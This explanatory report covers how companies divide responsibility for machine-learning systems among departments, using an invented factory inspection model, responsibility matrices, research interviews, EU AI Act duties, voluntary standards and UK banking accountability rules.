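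Companies also need to tell teams about changes. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study suggested announcing planned changes to data or infrastructure in advance. The textbook chapter recommends telling only the teams a change affects, because important messages are easy to miss when everything is announced to everyone. It also recommends keeping a written list of contacts, because informal arrangements between colleagues end when one of them leaves.

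An agreement also does little to change incentives. The sensor department gains nothing from giving notice of a change unless its own manager cares whether it does. Speakers in Mailach and Siegmund's study recommended showing data producers who uses their data and what a change can break, but some said their companies had not solved this problem.

### A shared platform team

A platform team builds and runs tools for every project. It might provide a feature store, which keeps one agreed way of calculating each input, and a model registry, which stores each model with its code, data and test results. Sharing these tools saves scarce engineers from building the same thing several times. It also makes handovers more orderly, because a team cannot register a model without supplying the information the next team needs.

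Mailach and Siegmund consider such tools useful but say they often ease a problem's symptoms without removing its cause. A registry can store the name of a model's owner, but someone still has to choose the owner, and the platform team may have no duty to check the model itself.

When an organisation builds shared tools also matters. Jönsson and colleagues found that less mature organisations often got quick results from individual projects but struggled to expand because each project had its own tools. Highly centralised organisations could invest heavily in shared frameworks and get little value from them. The organisations that matured successfully moved back and forth between projects and shared tools, using early projects to shape the tools. The researchers advise beginners not to build a full framework at once. This advice is more credible because it runs somewhat against the interests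 of several members of their consortium, who sell computing infrastructure.

### A technical lead or mediator

Someone who understands both ML and software can translate between departments and notice when one group's plan will cause trouble for another. Nahar and colleagues saw benefits where managers had both kinds of knowledge and could direct the product and model teams towards the same goals. The speakers Mailach and Siegmund studied recommended mediators, or at least a shared dictionary of terms. In the semiconductor study, P01 described a more formal version of this role, in which software architects decide which projects go to outside partners and keep everyone informed through one channel.

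People with both kinds of knowledge are hard to find, and each can become a bottleneck. They may also lack authority over other departments. P11's manager understood ML well, but other departments owned the data storage and the platform, so P11 still wanted a technical mentor to help the team deal with those departments. Azamnouri and colleagues suggest rotating the lead role, which would spread the knowledge, but each new lead would have to build contacts again.

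One way to compare the five arrangements is to ask what would happen on the inspection line if the sensor department planned to install brighter lamps:

| Arrangement | How the change should come to light | A likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One named owner | The department tells the owner, who has a data scientist test the model | The owner cannot get a data scientist |
| One team | A technician mentions the lamps at the morning meeting | The company has disbanded the team |
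| Written agreements | The department gives ten days' notice | The agreement covers cameras but not lamps |
| Platform team | An automatic check flags the brighter images after the change | Nobody has to act on the flag |
| Technical lead | The lead hears of the plan and sees that it affects the model | The lead is busy with another project |

The arrangements fail in different ways, so each can make up for gaps in the others. An automatic check would catch a change that the agreement had left out, and an owner would have to act on the warning. Combining all five would be expensive, though, and a small manufacturer might do well enough with an owner, one written page about equipment changes and a brightness check.

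### What the semiconductor staff proposed

Azamnouri and colleagues asked their 12 participants what would help and grouped the answers into 19 approaches. Regular meetings came up most often. Seven participants recommended talking to each other directly at an early stage, and five wanted colleagues to learn more about software and ML. Four wanted clear roles and duties, three wanted a technical manager, and three wanted clear goals. Nine of the approaches had only one supporter each, and for six of them that was the same data scientist, P01.

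Participants valued meetings for keeping people informed. P01's team divides up the possible model designs, then meets to compare results and choose one. Mailach and Siegmund's speakers also favoured regular sessions in which teams present their work, and some of Nahar and colleagues' participants recommended weekly meetings for everyone. Meetings need few resources and are easy to start, which may explain some of their popularity.

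But meetings do not oblige anyone to act afterwards. Azamnouri and colleagues matched each of the 19 approaches to the challenges it might address. They matched meetings to five challenges, including unclear goals and not knowing what others are working on, but the only approach they matched to unclear roles was making roles clear. They matched no approach to staff shortages or work overload, perhaps because participants could not hire anyone themselves.

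P02, a software developer, gave a good reason for defining roles. ML is so complex that nobody has time to understand all of their colleagues' work, so people need to know who is looking after the parts of a project they cannot follow.

The best example of early conversation is P07's integration task, which took about two hours instead of the estimated 100 once the departments had talked. A one-hour meeting of four people takes four working hours, so such meetings would save time overall even if only one in 24 saved 98 hours. However, nobody recorded how many saved nothing, and people are more likely to remember one that saved a lot of time. A conversation also helps only the people who took part, so the next project may have to repeat it unless someone writes down what they agreed.

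### A responsibility matrix for the inspection line

A responsibility matrix is a table that states, for each task, who is responsible for doing it, who is accountable, who must be consulted and who must be informed. Project managers often call it a RACI chart, after the initials of these four roles. Azamnouri and colleagues suggest using such matrices to keep duties clear while people continue to move between projects.

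*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes a table for assigning responsibility in its method for outside assessors. The table covers six groups of people, from leaders to affected communities, across five stages of work. All 30 cells are blank because the right level of involvement differs between systems. Each company therefore has to fill in its own table, and the disagreements this raises may be as useful as the finished table.

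Suppose the invented manufacturer makes the head of production software the owner of the inspection system. Its first draft might look like this:

| Task | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted first | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a camera or lamp | Sensor department | Head of sensors | Data scientist | Owner, shift supervisor |
| Check the day's images | Data platform group | Head of data platform | Data scientist, sensor department | Owner |
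| Retrain the model | Data scientist | Owner | Plant inspectors | Shift supervisor |
| Answer an alert at night | On-call software engineer | Owner | Shift supervisor | Data scientist |
| Switch the model off | Shift supervisor | Owner | On-call engineer | Plant manager, data scientist |

The draft lists a data scientist in every row, but the company moved its data scientists to other work when the project closed. The draft makes this gap easy to see, whereas before, each department could assume that somebody in data science was still looking after the model.

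Another gap is in the retraining row, which lists the inspectors as people to consult even though the data scientist needs them to label images. If two inspectors each label the same 2,000 images at 15 seconds per image, so that the company can measure their agreement, the work takes about 17 hours between them. The inspectors belong in the column for people who do the work, and the plant manager has to agree to lend them.

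When an alert comes at night, the on-call engineer can see whether the program is running but not whether its scores make sense, so the data scientist could give her a rule in advance. The model normally rejects about 99 parts a day, or 33 in an eight-hour shift. If it rejects fewer than 15 in a shift, which would happen by chance less than once a year, she should treat the model as faulty. This rule would catch a camera knocked out of position but not a slowly ageing lamp.

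The last row shows that the company has planned how to switch the model off but not what to do next. If no inspectors work at night, the shift supervisor can only stop the line or set aside the shift's roughly 3,300 parts until morning. Either choice costs money, and a supervisor who expects blame for lost production may leave a doubtful model running. The owner should decide beforehand, in writing, which losses are acceptable.

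The draft also leaves out who may switch the model back on. It would make sense to treat this like releasing a new model, with the owner deciding after hearing a data scientist's advice. Otherwise, the morning shift could restart the model just because the line was falling behind.

### What a matrix cannot do

Naming someone in a responsibility matrix does not give them authority. The draft requires the sensor department to consult a data scientist before it changes a lamp, but does not let the data scientist delay the work. If the two disagree, the owner cannot overrule the head of sensors, who runs a different department, so a manager above both the owner and the head of sensors has to approve the matrix and settle disputes.

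A matrix does not free up time for the work either. Suppose each of the manufacturer's nine ML products needs 38 days of a data scientist's time a year: 20 for retraining, 12 for reviewing its checks and six for testing equipment changes. That is 342 days in total. If the six data scientists each work 220 days a year, maintenance would take up about a quarter of the department's time. Unless the department head gives up some new projects, the matrix will only add work for people who are already busy.

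Performance reviews can make this worse. According to *Interdisciplinary Teams*, companies may judge software engineers by the features they deliver, operators by how rarely the system is down, and data scientists by gains in accuracy. A data scientist judged this way gets no credit for spending a day confirming that new lamps do no harm.

Assigning a task to a job title does not guarantee that the person who holds it has the necessary skills. In Jönsson and colleagues' consortium, "data scientist" could mean an analyst who prepares figures for human decisions, someone who trains models for practical use, or an expert who also understands uncertainty, monitoring and operational risk. The analyst might be unable to tell whether the inspection model had drifted. The researchers advise companies to check which skills a team has, especially for high-risk systems.

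The names also go out of date. If the matrix names 12 people, and each independently has a one in five chance of changing jobs within a year, the chance that every name is still right at the end of the year is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Listing positions instead of people helps, as long as the positions are permanent and someone keeps a record of who holds them.

Kim and colleagues encountered the problems of mixed roles and staff turnover when they tried their method on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging documents at a large private firm, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. In the housing project, three of the seven people they interviewed each described themselves as designer, developer and deployer. A matrix could list these as separate roles that check one another, even though the same people filled all three. Three successive teams had worked on the housing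 model, and one person who used its results found it hard to answer questions about work done long before.

### How much of this has anyone tested?

Nahar and colleagues sent a draft of their findings to their participants, and the ten who replied all generally agreed with it. This suggests that participants recognised the findings, but not that the recommendations work. Jönsson and colleagues refined their framework until it fitted the organisations in their workshops, but did not compare results before and after anyone adopted it. Some of Mailach and Siegmund's speakers had reorganised their own teams and said it helped. This is closer to a test, but it relies on the impressions of speakers who have reason to judge their own changes favourably.

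Kim and colleagues went further by applying their method to real systems, although only after the work had been done. They learned that the private firm had built its tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI. One employee described it as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed it. An assessment at the start might have prevented the waste, but the researchers could not test this because the firm had already abandoned the tool.

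Six outside experts generally found the method sound and usable, though one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. The research received funding from the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services. Kim and colleagues say their evidence is preliminary and that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study in which researchers help organisations carry out the recommendations, follow them over time and compare them with others that use a different approach or continue as before.

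Software security is a rough parallel. According to *Interdisciplinary Teams*, companies first tried to teach security to all their developers, who resisted because it distracted them from their main work. It worked better to teach developers just enough to recognise a problem and call in an expert, and to build some checks into tools and approval steps. The chapter gives no figures for the improvement. If ML is similar, the sensor department needs to know that a model depends on its lamps and whom to call before changing them, but it does not need a course in statistics.

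A company can test whether its own matrix works without waiting for a large study. On several nights before and after introducing the matrix, the manufacturer could feed darkened images to a test copy of the inspection model and time how long the alert takes to reach someone who can switch off the real one. If the typical time falls from nine hours to 20 minutes, the matrix has probably helped. If the alert still doesn't reach that person until morning, the matrix has not changed who responds.

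## What do laws and standards require companies to assign, and does it help?

Most laws hold the company responsible for its products and let it decide who does what internally. Fewer laws and rules require it to assign responsibilities, and UK banking rules also require banks to name individuals whom a regulator can fine. Most banks say this has improved behaviour, but the evidence is largely their own opinion. It is too early to judge the rules for AI because the EU has postponed the main requirements of its AI law to December 2027 and August 2028.

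### Answerable companies and assigned people

Suppose a cracked part from the invented inspection line injures someone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove that the part was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless, so the court does not need to know which department changed the lamps. The directive gives the company a financial reason to assign duties clearly but does not specify how.

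Other rules reach inside the company:

| Rule | What the company has to assign | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | Responsibilities of managers and staff for each part of quality management | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Human oversight, to people with the skills and authority for it | Same dates |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, Commitment 8 | Four kinds of responsibility for risk | Voluntary |
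| ISO/IEC 42001 | Roles and authority for managing AI | Voluntary, with optional certification |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Documented roles, including who can switch a system off | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | An internal safety team and an outside auditor | Voluntary, due by 31 December 2026 |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | A named senior manager for each area of the business | Binding on banks since March 2016 |

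### The EU AI Act

The AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into use, from the deployer, which uses it. One company can be both. ELOT's *prEN 18286*, a draft European standard, gives the example of a company that builds a system for its own internal use.

Providers must have a documented quality management system. *Article 17* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists 13 things the system must include. The last is "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for everything on the list, including data labelling, testing, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

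This would settle who is responsible for several of the tasks that had no obvious owner on the inspection line. However, the item on data covers work done before release, so it does not clearly require anyone to label new images for later retraining. The list also leaves out the decision to retire a model. Article 17 requires the company to write down who is responsible, but it contains nothing about giving those people authority.

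*Article 26* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They can otherwise organise the work as they like, so a matrix company could meet the duty with an overseer from any department, as long as that person is able to act. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisation chart and assume that it is enough. Such a chart would be especially poor proof of compliance in a matrix company.

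The third duty is to monitor systems after release. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans by 2 September 2027, with an optional template. The original Act would have made the template compulsory.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postpones Articles 17 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk under product safety law. The legislators said that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 72, but it covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article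 72 probably has little practical effect before those dates.

The inspection line may never fall under these duties. Under the Omnibus, a system intended only for quality control unrelated to safety does not have a safety function, so a model that looks for cosmetic scratches would probably not count as high-risk. A model that looks for cracks in brake parts is a harder case, because the definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people. Even then, the Act applies only if the model belongs to a product that the listed safety laws cover. For AI in machinery, the Omnibus moves the requirements into separate machinery rules, which the Commission must write so that they apply by August 2028. Many industrial companies could therefore run important models for years without any duty under the Act to say who looks after them.

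### What compliance would look like

Companies that want detailed instructions can follow EN 18286, a European standard for the quality management system in Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the bodies that wrote the standard, calls it the first published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The VDE, a German engineering association, describes a draft of the standard that made top management responsible and defined roles throughout the organisation.

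AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, proposes who should be responsible for each item of Article 17 in a table in its guide, similar to the responsibility matrices in the previous section. It suggests a legal specialist for the compliance strategy, a design team member for the design methods, a quality assurance team member for monitoring after release, and the chief data officer or the system's owner for the data. AESIA also recommends keeping testers separate from developers and writing people's responsibilities into their job descriptions.

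Job descriptions would help in a matrix company because they outlast a project. Assigning monitoring to quality assurance is less convincing. In the interviews at 28 organisations, some quality assurance departments had no experience of testing ML products, so a clear assignment could still go to people who cannot tell whether a model has drifted. Such tables are also easy to get wrong. The guide's table gives risk management to the chief data officer or system owner, but the explanation a few pages later suggests the chief risk officer.

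### Voluntary standards and promises

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for managing AI and to tell staff about them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published the same year, calls for documented roles and lines of communication, and for organisations to assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither document specifies which department should take on these responsibilities.

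One way to assign tasks is to give each one to whoever is best placed to do it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) divides tasks this way between the developer of a large model and the companies that build on it. Each should take the tasks for which it has enough information and capability, or much more than the others, and should pass on what the others need. The same principle works reasonably well between departments. On the inspection line, the sensor department would announce lamp changes and the data scientists would test the model, but the principle would not settle who should label images.

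The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Under its Commitment 8, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, developers of the most capable models define and allocate four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company manages serious risks
- **Ownership:** managing those risks
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the owners and checking on them
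- **Assurance:** giving an independent view of whether the arrangements work

The company also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which a responsibility matrix alone does not provide. The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

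A policy can easily describe roles without saying who holds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored published safety policies, partly on whether they defined an owner for every key risk. The chip maker NVIDIA received 50% on this point. NVIDIA says in its policy that it clearly defines roles and responsibilities for managing risk, but it does not mention risk owners or say who they are. It may well have named them internally, which a score based on published policies would not reflect.

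*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes internal auditors as one way to carry out the commitment. They can examine the model, the system around it and the company's management together, and keep checking as the systems change. This would suit a matrix company, where each department otherwise checks its own part. The paper argues for internal audit but does not test whether it prevents failures.

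In the United States, Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to set up the teams before they know the standards. How much the agreement helps will depend heavily on whether the standards require safety teams to have the power to delay a release.

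### Who thinks they own compliance?

These rules assume that somebody inside the company will take on the work. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies already used AI in their main business. Most worked in IT, cybersecurity, data analysis and business roles. Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments that worked in silos.

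In some companies, departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance, which they saw as paperwork that distracted them from their real goals. They thought another department should make sure they complied. Staff in roles such as marketing and business development tended to see accountability as the job of the compliance department or outside suppliers, but compliance teams were often too far from daily operations to oversee them effectively.

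Participants also disagreed about who was accountable for the system as a whole. Some were certain that it was the AI provider, wherever the data and components came from. Others thought accountability was unclear because so many groups contributed. McCormack and colleagues point out that the AI Act settles this by putting the main responsibility on the provider. That determines which company must answer to the authorities, but a provider with many departments still has to decide which of them does the work.

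Three participants mentioned AI councils or steering committees with members from several departments. These groups could settle disputes over ownership, although General Motors had many committees while its ignition switch went unrepaired.

The interviews also suggest that formal compliance can replace good practice. Participants said audits were more about having documents than about their quality. Some employees' bonuses depended on obtaining certificates, and companies could discuss problems with a paid outside auditor before the auditor wrote anything official. Two participants said auditors faced financial pressure to approve. The auditors whom the six American companies are about to hire could face the same pressure.

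The sample was small and came from the researchers' professional networks. It included no ML engineers, who might have claimed more of the work. The participants were also describing companies that did not yet have to comply with the high-risk duties. Some departments may become less reluctant once a fine is possible, but several participants doubted this because companies often treat fines as an acceptable risk.

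### The longest test: banking

Banks have had rules of this kind for much longer. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance on the risks of statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. It distinguished the people who develop a model, the business unit that owns and uses it, and the independent validators who challenge it. It also said that validators need the skills, incentives and standing to get their objections acted on, whereas the inspection line's departed data scientists had only the skills.

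Many banks fit such roles into "three lines". Business units own the risks they take, control departments challenge them, and internal auditors check both. Guidelines on the BIS website, which sets out international banking standards, describe the control functions as independent of management. Results have been mixed. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), by the financial industry standards body FMSB, reports that companies' efforts did not always change behaviour within or between the lines, and led to tensions. FMSB's later review of risks such as technology failures (2026), based on discussions with practitioners, concludes that ownership works best with the decision-makers closest to where a risk arises, as long as experts can challenge them.

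After the financial crisis, the UK added personal accountability for senior bank managers. A parliamentary commission had complained in 2013 that top bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires every bank to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and to keep a map of how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

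Some UK banking rules suit a matrix company. When two people share a responsibility, the regulators normally treat each as accountable for all of it, so neither can shift the blame to the other. When a manager leaves, the bank must take reasonable steps to give the successor the information they need. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, has also expected banks that use approved internal models to make a senior manager responsible for their overall approach to model risk.

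The Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, and a large majority of the banks and insurers it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. This is encouraging, but they may have answered favourably because they were responding to their own regulator and many had spent heavily on complying. Britain had also tightened its rules on bankers' bonuses after the crisis, which could have improved behaviour too. The evaluation did not compare misconduct at these companies with misconduct at similar companies without such a regime.

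One case gives a better idea of what naming a responsible person achieves. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. TSB's supplier, another company in the same group, had built and run the system. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the supplier was ready.

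The regime made it possible to hold an individual accountable for a failure at a handover, something investigators at General Motors found very difficult. But it did not prevent the failure, even though Abarca was already responsible for the area and knew he could be punished personally. The fine came five years after the event.

### Defensive paperwork and scapegoats

Naming people may encourage them to protect themselves instead of the customer. Suppose the inspection model behaves oddly, and the defects it might miss could cost money but not hurt anyone. Stopping the line would cost €30,000. Keeping it running carries a 5% chance of a €200,000 fault, an expected loss of €10,000. The company would do better to keep the line running, but a manager who faces a personal fine for faults and no penalty for lost production would stop it. A manager judged only on output might keep it running even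 if the chance of a fault were 30% and the expected loss €60,000.

The "reasonable steps" test reduces this problem because it judges what the manager did, not the outcome. But it also gives managers a reason to collect proof of every step. In July 2025, the UK government and the financial regulators proposed changes to reduce the regime's administrative burden. The proposals suggest that the paperwork had become a real burden, but they don't show that it was useless, because the government also wanted to make the financial sector more competitive.

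Scapegoating is harder to rule out, because a company can name a junior employee who has no power and then blame that person when something fails. The UK regime makes this difficult by covering only senior roles that the regulator approves. Article 26 of the AI Act gives overseers some protection by requiring that they have authority and support. Article 17 offers less, because a company could satisfy its wording by assigning post-release monitoring to a quality assurance employee who cannot stop anything.

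### What outsiders can see

Regulators may struggle to tell whether people in a company carry out the responsibilities they are assigned on paper. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for addressing a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. A company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, so these findings reveal little about who does what inside companies, but they do show that outsiders have little public information to judge by.

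The study also describes a more hopeful precedent, in which UK listed companies cut their carbon emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies after the UK began requiring them to report those emissions. A published emissions figure is much easier to check than a table of duties, but the comparison with companies outside the rule makes this evidence stronger than an opinion survey.

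The AI Act's two starting dates will allow a similar rough comparison. From December 2027 to August 2028, a company's hiring model will need an accountability framework, while a high-risk model in one of its products will not. Researchers could measure how long faults last in each kind of system before and after the first date. The two kinds differ in many ways, and some companies will prepare early for both dates, so a small difference would be hard to interpret.
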